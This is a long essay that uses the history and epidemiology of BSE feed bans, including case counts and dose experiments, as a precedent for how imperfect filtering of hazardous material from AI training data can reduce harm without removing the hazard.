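# The BSE feed bans as a precedent for excluding hazardous data from AI training

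## What the feed bans prohibited and what excluding data from training means

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. The classical form spreads when cattle eat the processed remains of infected cattle. From 1988 onward, governments banned processed cattle remains from the feed of cattle and other ruminants, such as sheep and goats. Some banned material still got into cattle feed, and tens of thousands of British cattle born after the first ban fell ill, but the epidemic shrank until classical BSE had almost disappeared.

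Some AI developers and researchers now apply the same kind of rule to training data. Before training, they remove a whole category of material, such as text about dangerous pathogens, in the hope that the model never gains the knowledge in it. Their filters miss some of this material, just as the feed bans failed to keep out all prohibited feed. The feed bans are an unusually well-documented attempt to keep a hazardous input out of a huge industrial supply, so it is reasonable to study them to see what an imperfect exclusion can achieve.

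The evidence on outcomes comes chiefly from Britain, continental Europe and Canada. The United States banned most mammalian protein from ruminant feed in 1997, but it never had a large epidemic. APHIS, the animal health service of the US agriculture department, reports in *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* that the country has found one classical case, in 2003, in a cow that had come from Canada. Its six later cases, the last in 2023, were of atypical BSE, which, according to APHIS, seems to arise rarely and spontaneously, mostly in older cattle. Because the country had so little BSE, its low case count is weak evidence that the ban worked, and the American rule is useful mainly as a record of how a government administers such a ban.

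### How cattle came to eat cattle

Veterinary scientists first identified BSE in the United Kingdom in 1986. According to the most widely accepted theory, the infectious agent is a prion, an abnormal form of a protein that cattle normally produce. The preamble to a later feed rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Substances Prohibited From Use in Animal Food or Feed* (2008), summarised what scientists knew about the disease. The agent resists heat and normal sterilisation and provokes no ordinary immune response. A laboratory can confirm the disease only by examining the brain after death. Cattle do not catch it from casual contact with one another. Roughly 90 percent of the infectivity in a sick animal is in the brain and spinal cord.

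The disease is also slow. In GAO's *Mad Cow Disease* (2005), auditors working for the US Congress put the incubation period in cattle at two to eight years, during which nobody can detect the infection. A calf that ate infected meal early in 1988 might have looked healthy until 1993. Cases therefore kept appearing for years after a ban whatever the ban did, and the raw count of sick animals is a poor guide to whether it worked. The informative animals are the ones born after a ban took effect, since the ban should have kept their feed clean from the first day. The usual name for such an animal is a born-after-the-ban case. (Infection from the mother would be another explanation, but by 2008 FDA considered it unlikely at any rate that mattered.)

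The infected meal came from renderers, which collect dead farm animals and the parts of slaughtered animals that people don't eat. They cook this waste, separate off the fat and grind the dry solids into a protein powder called meat and bone meal (MBM). Feed mills bought MBM as an ingredient, and some of it went to cattle. When an infected cow was rendered, its brain went into a batch of meal that was fed to many calves, some of which were later rendered themselves. Cooking did not reliably inactivate the infectious agent. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 June 1994 concerning certain protection measures* (1994) cites its veterinary committee's view that nobody could yet define a commercial rendering process sure to inactivate the agent completely.

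It is less certain how the first cattle became infected. The European Commission believed the source was sheep with scrapie, an older disease of the same family. Three years later, the FDA called scrapie only a possible cause.

Feed mills commonly make rations for several species with the same machinery. If a mill runs a pig or poultry ration that contains MBM and then a cattle ration that should contain none, whatever stays behind in the mixer or on the conveyor goes into the cattle feed. This remainder is called carry-over. Cross-contamination is a wider term that also covers shared storage bins and trucks. Even careful cleaning may not be enough, and FDA conceded that a mill without fully dedicated equipment may be unable to prevent carry-over completely. A farmer who keeps both pigs and cattle can also give the pig feed to the cattle.

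### From cattle feed to all feed

Great Britain banned ruminant protein from ruminant feed in 1988. Northern Ireland followed in 1989, according to a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1997). Pigs and poultry could still eat meat and bone meal (MBM) made from cattle.

A ban on feeding only ruminant protein to ruminants depends on inspectors being able to tell it from other protein, which is hard after cooking and grinding. For this reason, the European Commission told member states in 1994 to stop feeding ruminants any mammalian protein, including pig protein, although its scientific advisers had concluded that ruminant protein was the only significant source of the disease. A state that could enforce a system for telling the proteins apart could apply to keep the narrower ban, and according to Hansard, Denmark had such a system. The Commission's rule is the clearest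 example of a category ban, which excludes a whole class of input because some of it is hazardous and nobody can reliably pick out the hazardous part.

The 1994 measure still covered only feed for ruminants. Britain went further on 4 April 1996, when it became illegal to feed mammalian MBM to any farmed livestock, including fish and horses, according to *BSE feed controls*, a guidance page from Northern Ireland's agriculture department (DAERA). The rest of the European Union went further still at the start of 2001, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 4 December 2000 concerning certain protection measures* (2000) suspended the feeding of nearly all processed animal protein to animals farmed for food. The decision cited BSE in some member states' cattle born in 1995 or later, after the 1994 ban, "systematic failures" found by inspections in several countries, and scientific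 advice to consider a temporary ban wherever cross-contamination of cattle feed could not be ruled out. It also ordered states to withdraw existing stocks from the market, the distribution chain and farm stores. The Council first set the suspension to lapse after six months, but Regulation 999/2001, which DAERA lists as the basis of the EU controls, continued a similar ban.

Canada and the United States took a different approach. Their 1997 bans covered only ruminant feed. A decade later, they still allowed most cattle protein in pig and poultry feed but banned the most infectious tissues from all animal feed, so that any pig feed that got into cattle feed would carry much less of the agent. Canada tightened its ban first, and the Government of Canada (2007) announced the change on the day it took effect. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Relating to Harmonization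 of the Enhanced Feed Ban* (2026) explains that cases had pointed to prions still present in the feed system after the 1997 ban. The United States followed with the 2008 rule already mentioned, which supplemented the one in FDA's *Substances Prohibited From Use in Animal Food or Feed* (1997).

| In force from | Where | Material excluded | Feed covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Great Britain | Ruminant protein | Ruminant feed | Hansard |
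| 1994 | European Union | Mammalian protein | Ruminant feed | European Commission |
| 4 April 1996 | United Kingdom | Mammalian MBM | Feed for all farmed livestock | DAERA |
| 4 August 1997 | United States | Most mammalian protein | Ruminant feed | FDA |
| 1997 | Canada | Most mammalian protein | Ruminant feed | Canada Gazette |
| 1 January 2001 | European Union | Processed animal protein, with a few exceptions | Feed for all animals farmed for food | Council of the European Union |
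| 12 July 2007 | Canada | Specified risk material (the cattle tissues most able to transmit BSE) | All animal feed, pet food and fertiliser | Government of Canada |
| 27 April 2009 (rule of 2008) | United States | Brains and spinal cords of cattle aged 30 months or more, and certain carcasses | All animal feed | FDA |

The two later North American rules cover different cattle tissues. Canada's list includes the skull, eyes, tonsils and certain nerve clusters of older cattle, and part of the small intestine of cattle of any age. American regulators left most of these off their list, reasoning that the brain and spinal cord hold about 90% of the infectivity. In July 2026 the Canadian government proposed adopting the American list for pig and poultry feed, pet food and fertiliser, while keeping the ban on feeding most mammalian protein to ruminants. Its reasons, published in the Canada Gazette,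 were cost, competition with American producers, and risk assessments that found no increase in BSE risk provided the other safeguards hold.

### The United States rule of 1997

The FDA wrote its first BSE feed rule before anyone had diagnosed the disease in the United States. The rule classified protein from mammalian tissues, when used in ruminant feed, as a food additive that experts did not generally recognise as safe. Under food law, any ruminant feed containing it was therefore adulterated and illegal.

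The agency had first proposed something narrower, a ban on protein from ruminants and mink. Comments from industry changed its mind. Renderers and feed mills, it learned, usually mixed ruminant and non-ruminant protein together, so that a batch of "other" mammalian meal could well contain cattle. FDA concluded that covering all mammals would be easier to implement, and then cut exceptions back out of the category. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Animal proteins prohibited in ruminant feed*, keeps the exemptions of 1997:

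- blood and blood products
- gelatin
- milk and milk proteins
- inspected meat that a kitchen has cooked and offered to people and a processor has then heated again for feed, which in practice means plate waste
- any product whose only mammalian protein comes from pigs or horses

(A clause on tallow, the rendered fat, joined the list in 2008. In 1997 the agency treated tallow as outside the rule because it is not a protein.)

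The FDA defended the exemptions from its feed ban as posing minimal risk. The available data suggested that some of the exempt materials did not transmit the agent. Plate waste had passed inspection and had been heat-treated twice, and the industry could produce some materials without mixing them with suspect ones. The FDA rejected requests to exempt hearts, kidneys and muscle meat. Some tissues had not been studied adequately. Slaughterhouses could not guarantee that they would separate muscle from nerve tissue attached to the spinal cord, and a renderer receiving a load of offal could not easily tell where it came from. For each exemption, the agency therefore considered both whether the material was safe and whether the industry could keep it separate.

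Farmers could also still feed cattle poultry litter, which GAO describes as a mixture of poultry waste, bedding and spilled feed. Poultry could lawfully eat cattle meat and bone meal, so some of the banned protein could legally return to cattle through the spilled feed.

The duties on firms were mostly paperwork and procedure. Anyone who made or sold feed material that contained, or might contain, the banned protein had to label it "Do not feed to cattle or other ruminants" and keep records to track it from receipt through processing to sale. Retail pet food did not need the label. Farms that fed ruminants had to keep invoices and labels for any feed containing animal protein. The minimum retention period for records was one year, shorter than BSE's incubation period of two to eight years.

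A firm that handled both banned and permitted protein, and meant to keep them apart, could either maintain separate equipment or use clean-out procedures "adequate to prevent carry-over". It had to write those procedures down and show them to inspectors. The Code of Federal Regulations sets no numerical limit on how much may remain after cleaning and does not require mills to test their feed. It offers only an incentive to test, in that a renderer could be exempt from the labelling and record-keeping duties if it routinely used a validated test for the agent or a validated process that deactivated it. The agency evidently hoped that technology would one day make the category ban unnecessary.

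### How a training corpus is made

A training corpus is the collection of text, images or other data from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, most of it usually comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers fetch and store enormous numbers of pages without anyone reading them first. Many teams instead download an existing archive, or someone else's cleaned version of one, add material, and sometimes publish the result for others to build on. A document that one team's cleaning misses can therefore end up in corpora whose makers never saw the original page.

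The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated documents. Its main purpose is to avoid wasting compute on copies, but it also changes how often the model is trained on hazardous material. Deduplication may reduce a harmful page from a hundred copies to one but leave a paraphrase of it in the data.

A data filter is a keyword list or a classifier (a smaller model that scores each item) used to decide what to keep out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the main corpus, were kept. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest. A milder version, used only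 in the final stage of training, passed them to a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text, and discarded only those that scored above a threshold. For that stage, the strict filter removed 9.36 percent of documents and the milder one 4.96 percent.

The strict filter is a category ban in the same sense as the European decision of 1994. A word list cannot distinguish a weapons-relevant paper from a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary, so the filter removes both. The classifier is comparable to Denmark's system for distinguishing proteins, because it lets the developer ban less but requires relying on the classifier to tell the papers apart. Either method can miss a document that discusses a dangerous technique, since the document may contain fewer than two listed words or score just under the threshold. The residue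 is what remains of an excluded category after filtering.

Last, the developer mixes sources and decides how often the model will see each. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens (fragments of words) of deduplicated web text, and then on 50 billion more in which they raised the share of instructional and specialist material. A developer who filtered only the web text could still let hazardous data in at the second stage, much as a feed mill that cleaned its mixer could still contaminate the feed by loading it into a dirty truck. The researchers filtered both stages. Their classifier used less than one percent of the computation that training required, so computation is not much of an obstacle, at least for this category of data.

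People want to exclude several kinds of data, for different reasons. Pathogen data is hazardous because of what a model might learn from it and pass on. This category is hard to define because much of the data is legitimate science. O'Brien and colleagues measured "proxy" knowledge, facts close enough to the dangerous ones to stand in for them but harmless enough to publish in a test. Each sexual abuse image of a child records a crime against a real child, and holding a copy is itself an offence in many countries, so leaving even one in a corpus is wrong even if the model learns nothing from it. The law defines other illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda, and the definition varies by country.

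### Less harm, or no hazard

We can judge any leaky ban by whether it reduces the harm and by whether it removes the hazard. For BSE, the harm is the number of cattle that fall ill and the number of people who catch the human disease that scientists have linked to eating infected beef. The hazard is any material still in the feed chain that can infect an animal.

The feed bans have helped make classical BSE very rare, but nobody can say that the agent is gone. In July 2026, Canada Gazette reported only two confirmed classical cases worldwide since 2017, both in the United Kingdom. The following month, the journalist Philip Case (2026) reported another in *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway*, in a cow on a Scottish farm, 38 years after the first British ban. As of early December, investigators had been unable to explain the case, according to FarmingUK's *Investigators unable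 to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026). An unexplained infection does not prove that feed was contaminated.

As with the feed bans, filtering training data can reduce harm without removing the hazard. A filter reduces harm to the extent that the finished model knows less, or can do less, than one trained on all the data. Whether it removes the hazard depends on what a model can still learn from the hazardous data the filter missed, and on whether someone can restore the missing knowledge after training. With abuse imagery, any images left in the dataset are also a hazard, whatever the model has learned.

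## Cattle infected after the bans, and where their feed came from

Britain's first feed ban took effect on 18 July 1988, and ministers published counts of BSE cases in cattle born after the ban in written answers to Parliament. The fullest of these answers, the UK Parliament's *HL Deb 29 March 2001 vol 624 c64WA* (2001), lists the cases vets had confirmed in Great Britain by year of birth. Cattle born in 1987, the last full year before the ban, account for 36,876 cases, more than any other birth year. Those born in 1989 account for 12,652, and those born in 1994 for 1,351.

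The UK Parliament's *HC Deb 20 October 1993 vol 230 cc261-2W* (1993) and *HC Deb 09 June 1995 vol 261 c327W* (1995) give earlier counts of the same kind. In the table, a dash means that the answer gives no figure.

| Year of birth | Cases known in October 1993 | Cases known in June 1995 | Cases known in March 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | – | – | 36,876 |
| 1988, after the ban | 3,499 | 9,983 | – |
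| 1989 | 772 | 7,858 | 12,652 |
| 1990 | 6 | 1,589 | 5,647 |
| 1991 | 0 | 116 | 4,591 |
| 1992 | 0 | 1 | 3,201 |
| 1993 | – | – | 2,454 |
| 1994 | – | – | 1,351 |
| 1995 | – | – | 379 |
| 1996 | – | – | 5 |

The 2001 answer does not separate cattle born before the ban in 1988 from those born after it. The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry under Lord Phillips that reported in 2000, put the number born after the ban that year at nearly 12,000. Adding those born in later years brings the total to about 42,000. The true number must be higher, because the government had no birth year for another 43,322 cases, almost a quarter of the British total.

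In October 1993, more than five years after the ban, vets had confirmed BSE in only six cattle born in 1990 and in none born later. A minister could have concluded in good faith that the ban had almost stopped new infections within eighteen months. But cattle born in 1990 were not yet four years old, and most of the infected ones still looked healthy. By March 2001 that birth year had produced 5,647 cases. The count was still badly incomplete in June 1995, ten months before Britain extended its ban to all farmed animals. Vets had by then found 117 cases in cattle born in 1991 and 1992, out of an eventual total of at least 7,792. (For the same reason, the last two rows of the table are probably too low. Cattle born in 1995 were only five or six years old in March 2001.)

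### Old stocks, deliberate sales and shared mills

The BSE Inquiry found that banned protein still reached cattle in several ways. When the ban began, the feed trade and farmers held stocks made under the old rules, and some used them up. Some firms deliberately sold feed containing the banned protein. Mills that lawfully put meat and bone meal in pig and poultry feed contaminated the cattle feed they made on the same lines.

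Leftover feed could be used or sold only until stocks ran out, so calves born in the second half of 1988 would have been the most exposed to it, and calves born in 1990 much less so. Carry-over could continue for as long as mills handled MBM for pigs and poultry, which they did until 1996. So even if leftover feed caused most of the early infections, carry-over would have caused a growing share of the later ones.

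The birth-year counts fit this account. Calves born between the ban and the end of 1988 produced roughly 2,200 cases per month of births, falling to about 1,050 for those born in 1989 and 470 for 1990. The decline then slowed, to about 380 in 1991, 270 in 1992 and 200 in 1993. One source of infection that ended quickly and another that persisted would produce this pattern. The evidence is only rough because cows do not calve evenly through the year and nobody recorded which route had infected which animal.

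The geographical pattern of cases gave better evidence of the persistent source. *BSE risk and the use of meat and bone meal* (Ducrot, Paul and Calavas, 2013) describes a 1996 analysis by the British epidemiologist John Wilesmith, which found that the incidence of BSE among cattle born after the 1988 ban varied from place to place with the ratios of cattle to pigs and cattle to poultry. There would be no particular reason to expect this pattern if old stocks had been the main problem. Wilesmith concluded that pig and poultry feed had accidentally contaminated cattle feed.

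He could not establish whether this happened at the mill, in transport or on the farm. Very small amounts may have been enough to infect cattle, since as little as one milligram of infected brain did so in a feeding experiment.

### Cases born after the later bans

Officials treat Britain's wider ban of April 1996 as effective only from 1 August of that year. Alarcon, Wall and colleagues (2022), in *Classical BSE in Great Britain*, counted 181,122 classical cases in Great Britain up to 2021. Of these, 178 (about one in a thousand) were in cattle born after 31 July 1996. Vets have since confirmed two more such cases, one in Ayrshire in May 2024 and one in Dumfries and Galloway in August 2026, for a total of 180 in cattle born after that date.

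The first of the 180 cases was found in 2000, and the yearly count peaked at 38 in 2003. Four have been found since 2015, in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2026. The Canadian government's figure of two classical cases worldwide between 2017 and July 2026 is therefore at least one too low. The most recent full year without a classical case was 2025. FarmingUK reports that Great Britain tested 92,324 cattle that year and found two cases of BSE, both atypical.

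The 180 cases and the 42,000 are not directly comparable. For most of the epidemic, vets learned of cases from farmers who reported sick cows, and 98.9 percent of all British classical cases were found this way. From about 2001, Britain also tested large numbers of cattle that nobody suspected of having BSE, including animals that had died on farms. This testing found 136 of the 178 cases that Alarcon and colleagues counted among cattle born after the 1996 ban. Had Britain searched as hard in the early 1990s, it would have found more infected animals then. The 180 cases also come from more than twenty years of births, compared with eight for the 42,000. The real fall in infection was therefore probably steeper than the difference between the two totals.

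The reference count for the European Union is 60 cases, in eleven countries, among cattle born after the total feed ban of 2001. It comes from *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban*, a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) by Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2017). The starting date is 1 January 2001 for countries that were already members and 1 May 2004 for the central and eastern European countries that joined then. Some cases are of unknown type, and five of the classical ones were in animals born between 2006 and 2011. The United Kingdom accounts for 24 of the 60. Most of these also appear in the British count, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

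Canada found two cases in January 2005, and one of the animals had been born shortly after the Canadian ban of 1997. That discovery set off a review of the ban, which the government tightened in 2007.

The United States has no known classical BSE case in an animal born after its 1997 feed ban. The Canadian-born cow that inspectors found in Washington State in 2003 was born before that ban, according to Insurance Journal (2017). If the country's six atypical cases arose spontaneously, as APHIS believes, a feed ban would not have prevented them.

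### Comparing infected farms with healthy ones

By the time a vet diagnoses BSE, the feed that infected the animal is usually long gone. Ducrot and colleagues noted that nobody could detect the BSE agent in feed, so testing a sample would not have helped much. Epidemiologists therefore had to infer the source of infection from case-control studies, in which they ask the same questions about infected animals or farms and a comparison group without the disease, then look for exposures that are more common among the cases.

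France banned MBM from cattle feed in July 1990 and found its first case in an animal born after that ban about five years later. A 2007 case-control study by Jarrige and colleagues examined what such animals had eaten when young. The odds of having eaten bought concentrates, the compound feed that mills make for cattle, were 6.8 times as high for the cases as for the controls. Farms that also kept poultry on compound feed had a higher risk too.

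Contamination only on farms would not explain why cattle feed from a mill carried extra risk, and contamination only at mills would not explain why it mattered whether a farm kept chickens. Ducrot and colleagues therefore conclude that contamination could have occurred at the factory, in transport or on the farm. Farmers had to remember what they had fed a calf years earlier, which weakens any study of this kind. But if poor memory affected both groups equally, it would tend to hide an association rather than create one.

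Abrial and colleagues also mapped the disease in France, and found in 2005 that cases among cattle born after the 1990 ban were more numerous where there were more pigs. Studies in Northern Ireland, Switzerland and Spain found the same relationship. Such a map is weak evidence on its own, because districts with many pigs may differ from others in many ways. Paul and colleagues therefore studied the mills themselves in 2007, using data that the agriculture ministry had collected from 1,014 French feed factories, and confirmed that using MBM in pig and poultry feed was a risk factor for BSE. In Switzerland, cattle farms within two kilometres of a feed manufacturer had higher odds of a case, as did those within ten.

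France added a second ban in July 1996, which removed the most infectious cattle tissues from all animal feed. Some cattle born after this ban still fell ill, and their geographic distribution resembled that of the infected cattle born just before it. Ducrot and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups had the same source of infection. This pattern would result if the ban had made the meal less infectious but had not stopped the cross-contamination.

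Researchers in Germany considered contaminated cattle feed a main route of infection, but they also suspected milk replacers, the powdered substitutes for cow's milk that farmers give to calves. Milk replacers could legally contain animal fat until 2000. Ducrot and colleagues treat this route as only a hypothesis, because no experiment has shown that fat from an infected cow carries the BSE agent.

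### British cases after the 1996 ban

The 1996 ban should have removed the obvious source of cross-contamination in Britain, but some cattle born after it still developed BSE. In a 2012 case-control study, Ortiz-Pelaez and colleagues compared 164 such cases, all born after July 1996, with 499 controls. According to Alarcon and colleagues, the controls were cattle born in the same period, and vets had suspected them of having BSE, but they tested negative.

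The study found a higher risk of BSE for calves that had eaten home-mixed concentrates in their first six months, alone or with bought feed, and for those on farms with a previous case. The infected animals tended to be older than the controls, but this may only reflect how vets found them. Vets identified all the controls through clinical suspicion, but most of the cases through routine testing.

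The French calves ate their feed while mills were still using MBM for other species, whereas the British calves ate theirs after mills could no longer lawfully use it. It is therefore not surprising that the main risk was feed from mills for the French calves and home mixing for the British ones.

Where it moved to is less clear. Ortiz-Pelaez and colleagues, and Wilesmith and colleagues in a related 2010 analysis, thought imported feed was a plausible source because the later cases were spread unusually evenly across the country. They would have expected a different pattern if the infection had come mainly from old feed left on farms or from a single British supplier. Home mixing could fit an imported source, since farmers who mix feed buy the raw ingredients, some of which may come from abroad. However, nobody has identified a contaminated shipment.

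Although cases were spread evenly across the country, Alarcon and colleagues found two small clusters when they searched the map again. Within a 1.6-kilometre radius in Dorset, three of the four cattle farms had a case between 2002 and 2006. In Somerset, four farms within a 17-kilometre radius each had a case over eight months in 2010 and 2011. The cause could be a local source, such as a shared delivery of feed, but the clusters involve only seven animals. Only 11 of the 165 affected farms in Great Britain had more than one case.

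Ryan and colleagues studied 44 cattle with BSE, also born after the tightened ban, from 40 herds in Northern Ireland. Dairy farms had higher odds of a case than other farms, and the cases clustered in space. They rejected spontaneous disease as an explanation and suggested feed as the cause instead. Alarcon and colleagues accept the clustering but point out that the study had few cases and no direct evidence that feed was the cause.

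An earlier British study of the first 11 cases born after the 1996 ban reported contaminated feed as the suspected source because all 11 animals had eaten commercial feed in their first year. This sort of evidence is easy to overread because the study had no control group. If nearly every British calf eats commercial feed, nearly every infected calf will have eaten it too, whatever caused the infection.

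### Mothers, farmyards and chance

Cattle born after a ban might have been infected by their mothers or by other animals in the herd rather than by feed. In a case-control study that began in 1993, British researchers found that neither route could account for most of the cases born after the 1988 ban. Few herds had many cases, and the share of each herd that fell ill declined along with the national epidemic, which would not be expected if the disease passed readily from cow to cow.

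Maternal infection might still explain a few individual cases. The European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee proposed ruling it out if the mother lived for at least two years after the birth and reached the age of six without clinical signs or a positive test. Many cattle can't be checked this way because their mothers were slaughtered too early.

The second alternative is that the agent persisted in the farm's soil or water after an infected cow had calved there or the farmer had buried a carcass. British farmers could legally bury dead stock until 1 May 2003. Wilesmith's and Ortiz-Pelaez's teams both doubted this explanation because the later cases were evenly spread geographically. However, Ortiz-Pelaez and colleagues also found that earlier BSE on a farm raised the risk. Environmental contamination would explain this, but so would a poorly cleaned old feed bin or repeated purchases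 from the same bad supplier.

Spontaneous disease is the hardest of the alternatives to assess because there is no direct test for it. Atypical BSE may be a spontaneous disease of cattle. Laboratories can distinguish it from classical BSE by the molecular mass of the prion protein, and the animal's age offers another clue. One Scottish cow with atypical BSE was 19 years old, according to *Epidemiological investigation of a single atypical BSE case in Dumfries and Galloway* (2025). British cattle with classical BSE that were born after the 1996 ban were on average 6.2 years old at detection between 2000 and 2010, and 8.8 in the following decade. The two cases in 2018 and 2021 were 5.4 and 6.6 years old.

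The strongest evidence against a spontaneous origin is the decline in cases. If classical BSE arose by chance in a small fraction of cattle, it should keep arising at about the same rate, whatever cattle eat. Instead, EU cases fell exponentially towards zero, at about 34 percent a year by one estimate, as they would if exposure were shrinking. Some of the last few cases could still have arisen spontaneously, since a very low background rate could go unnoticed for a long time during the decline.

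Infected feed may have reached more countries than the ones that found cases. More than half of the EU's member states found no BSE in cattle born after the total ban, but Ricci and colleagues calculated that the eleven countries with cases had 84.1 percent of the EU's total power to detect the disease. Some of the others may have tested too few cattle to find any cases.

### Why EFSA could not attribute any single case

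The European Commission asked EFSA whether feed could have caused the 60 cases and, if not, whether some of them were spontaneous. If classical BSE had another origin, the Commission would have had to consider additional control measures.

In September 2016, EFSA sent eight questions to the eleven countries, asking what their investigators had learned about each case and which explanation they thought most plausible. The answers varied so much in quality that Ricci and colleagues could draw no conclusion from them alone. They therefore also reviewed the scientific literature, data from national testing programmes and 54 reports by EU auditors.

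They judged feed a more likely source of infection than the mother, the environment, genetics or veterinary treatment. The contaminated feed might have been concentrate, milk replacer, or pig or poultry feed that had got into the cattle's ration on the farm. Auditors had found contaminated material in the EU after the total ban, so exposure through feed was possible. Mills produced so much feed that tests had rarely been sensitive enough to rule it out.

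Ricci and colleagues were much more cautious about individual animals. They could neither definitively attribute any of the 60 cases to feed nor exclude feed in any of them. British investigators had excluded it for one case, reported in 2009, but Ricci and colleagues thought the evidence was too uncertain to do so. Investigators usually arrive several years after the exposure. Farmers forget what they bought, and few farms have the documents to settle the question. These gaps also prevented EFSA from calling any case spontaneous, because that requires ruling out other causes.

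This is compatible with the population studies' stronger conclusions, because a study of many farms can show that contaminated feed raised the risk without showing that it infected a particular cow. Ducrot and colleagues reviewed evidence from several countries and concluded that contaminated feed had caused most if not all of the cases in cattle born after the early bans. EFSA's "most likely" is a weaker claim about a much smaller group of cattle, born when there was far less contaminated feed to find.

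### Feed from before 1996

The most recent British cases are particularly hard to explain because the animals were born some twenty years after the 1996 ban. APHA's *Report on the epidemiological investigation of a BSE case in Scotland* (2024) describes the British animal health agency's extensive search for a source. The Ayrshire cow was born in October 2016 on another farm, in Dumfries and Galloway. It had never undergone surgery or artificial insemination or received blood products, and its prion protein gene was of a common type. The investigators also checked what the farm's sheep ate and where the owner kept the dog food, which was in the house, where no calf could have reached it.

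Three cattle on the farm had BSE in 1991 and 1992, when it was still a dairy farm. The present owner bought it in 1992 and started a new beef herd, but the authorities killed that entire herd in 2001 during an outbreak of foot and mouth disease. The cow born in 2016 belonged to a herd that arrived in the autumn of 2001. If the old infection reached this cow, something other than the cattle must have carried it to the new herd.

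One possible source was a feed silo that stayed in use until 2017. Feed delivered before the 1996 ban might have stuck to its walls for two decades and then fallen into the calves' ration. APHA also considered contamination from earlier calvings, from nearby burials, and from the mother. The mother had gone to slaughter in April 2018 as a healthy animal, untested. That was about eighteen months after the calf's birth, just short of the two years the European committee would have required to rule her out. APHA rated all four explanations as very unlikely, with high uncertainty, and left the source undetermined.

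The investigators also traced 45 cattle that had been born or reared with the cow. Two had already gone for human consumption, and the other 43 tested negative. The whole group had eaten the same feed, so the negative results would be odd if every delivery had been contaminated. They would be less so if a single clump of old meal had come off a silo wall, since one calf might have eaten it and the others might not.

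The 2021 case in Somerset may also have come from feed in a silo. The farm had used the silo continuously since the early 1980s, and it held the pellets that the infected animal ate as a calf. The *Report on the epidemiological investigation of a single BSE case in Somerset* names leftover material in this silo as the most likely source, but still rates the event as very unlikely. Both ratings can be right because the investigators had to explain one infection among millions of cattle, and even the best explanation for such a rare event may be improbable.

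The 2026 case was similar. A seven-year-old cow died on 2 August. Nobody had noticed signs of BSE, but a routine test of dead farm cattle detected it. Investigators killed and tested 47 related animals or herd mates, all of which tested negative, and found no breach of the feed rules. According to FarmingUK, they gave three possible explanations, all highly unlikely, and one was again traces of old feed in a silo, which the farm had removed in 2021.

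If the silo theory is right, the later cases would be due to old feed that was lawful when the farm bought it, and do not show that mills or farmers were still breaking the ban. Earlier studies doubted that old feed on farms was the main source, but they covered animals found before 2010, and a minor source could have become the main one after the others had gone. The British government evidently takes the possibility seriously, because it advises farmers to replace any silo they used before 1 August 1996 or have it thoroughly cleaned.

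## Feeding experiments and transmission models: how small a dose infects and why the epidemic still shrank

Whether a leaky ban ends an epidemic depends on how little contaminated feed can infect a calf and how many further infections each infected animal causes. British scientists measured the infective dose by feeding diseased brain to calves, but epidemiologists have had to estimate the number of further infections with models.

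### Calves fed on infected brain

In January 1992 the Central Veterinary Laboratory, a research station of Britain's agriculture ministry, began feeding calves a paste made from the brainstems of cattle with BSE. The calves were four to six months old, according to *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy – A Review from the Perspective of Food Safety*. Ten calves ate 100 grams on each of three days. Three other groups of ten ate a single dose, which was 100 grams for one group, 10 for another and 1 for the third. In February 1998 the laboratory started a second round with smaller doses of the same pooled brain, down to one milligram, and kept the surviving animals for twelve years.

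*Bovine spongiform encephalopathy* (Konold, Arnold and colleagues, 2012) gives the final results. The table leaves out one calf in the 10-gram group, which died early of another disease.

| Brain eaten | Calves | Infected | Months from dose to definite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g over three days | 10 | 10 | 33–45 |
| 100 g | 10 | 10 | 31–60 |
| 10 g | 9 | 7 | 41–72 |
| 1 g (first round) | 10 | 7 | 45–72 |
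| 1 g (second round) | 5 | 3 | 58–73 |
| 100 mg | 15 | 8 | 53–98 |
| 10 mg | 15 | 2 | 56 and 109 |
| 1 mg | 15 | 1 | 68 |

One of the eight infected animals in the 100-milligram group never developed definite signs. The scientists killed it after 127 months because of a muscle disorder, and tests then found the abnormal prion protein in its brain.

From these results Konold and colleagues estimated that 0.15 grams of this brain would infect half the calves that ate it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.79 grams. (The interim estimate, from 2007, was 0.20 grams. EFSA's risk assessors still cited it in 2018, in *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk posed by processed animal protein*, but the difference is small beside the uncertainty.)

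The estimate comes from a dose-response curve, which shows how the size of an effect changes with the amount of exposure. (The same question arises for the residue in a filtered training corpus.) If *d* is the base-10 logarithm of the dose, measured in units of infectivity for mice, the fitted probability of infection is

1 / (1 + exp(3.01 − 1.12*d*)).

A gram of the brain held 10^3.5 of these units, so *d* is 3.5 for one gram and 0.5 for one milligram. The formula gives a risk of about 71 percent at one gram, 45 percent at 100 milligrams, 21 percent at 10 milligrams and 8 percent at one milligram. Cutting the dose a thousandfold, from a gram to a milligram, cuts the risk only about ninefold.

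With only one infection among 15 calves, the true risk at one milligram could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 30 percent. But the result is good evidence that a milligram can infect a calf, since none of the ten undosed calves in the second round developed BSE. Every dose the scientists tried infected at least one animal, so the experiment didn't find a safe dose.

Smaller doses also took longer to cause disease. The fitted average incubation period is about 50 months at 100 grams, 66 months at one gram and 100 months at one milligram. This slows the spread, because a cow that would take eight years to fall ill often goes to slaughter before most of the agent has built up in its brain.

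The calves differed from cattle on farms in two ways that could matter. They ate raw brain, whereas rendering would have destroyed some of the agent in MBM. The low-dose calves also ate a single meal, whereas a calf on contaminated feed might eat a little of the agent every day for weeks. The second round did not test whether repeated small doses add up.

### What officials assumed in 1988

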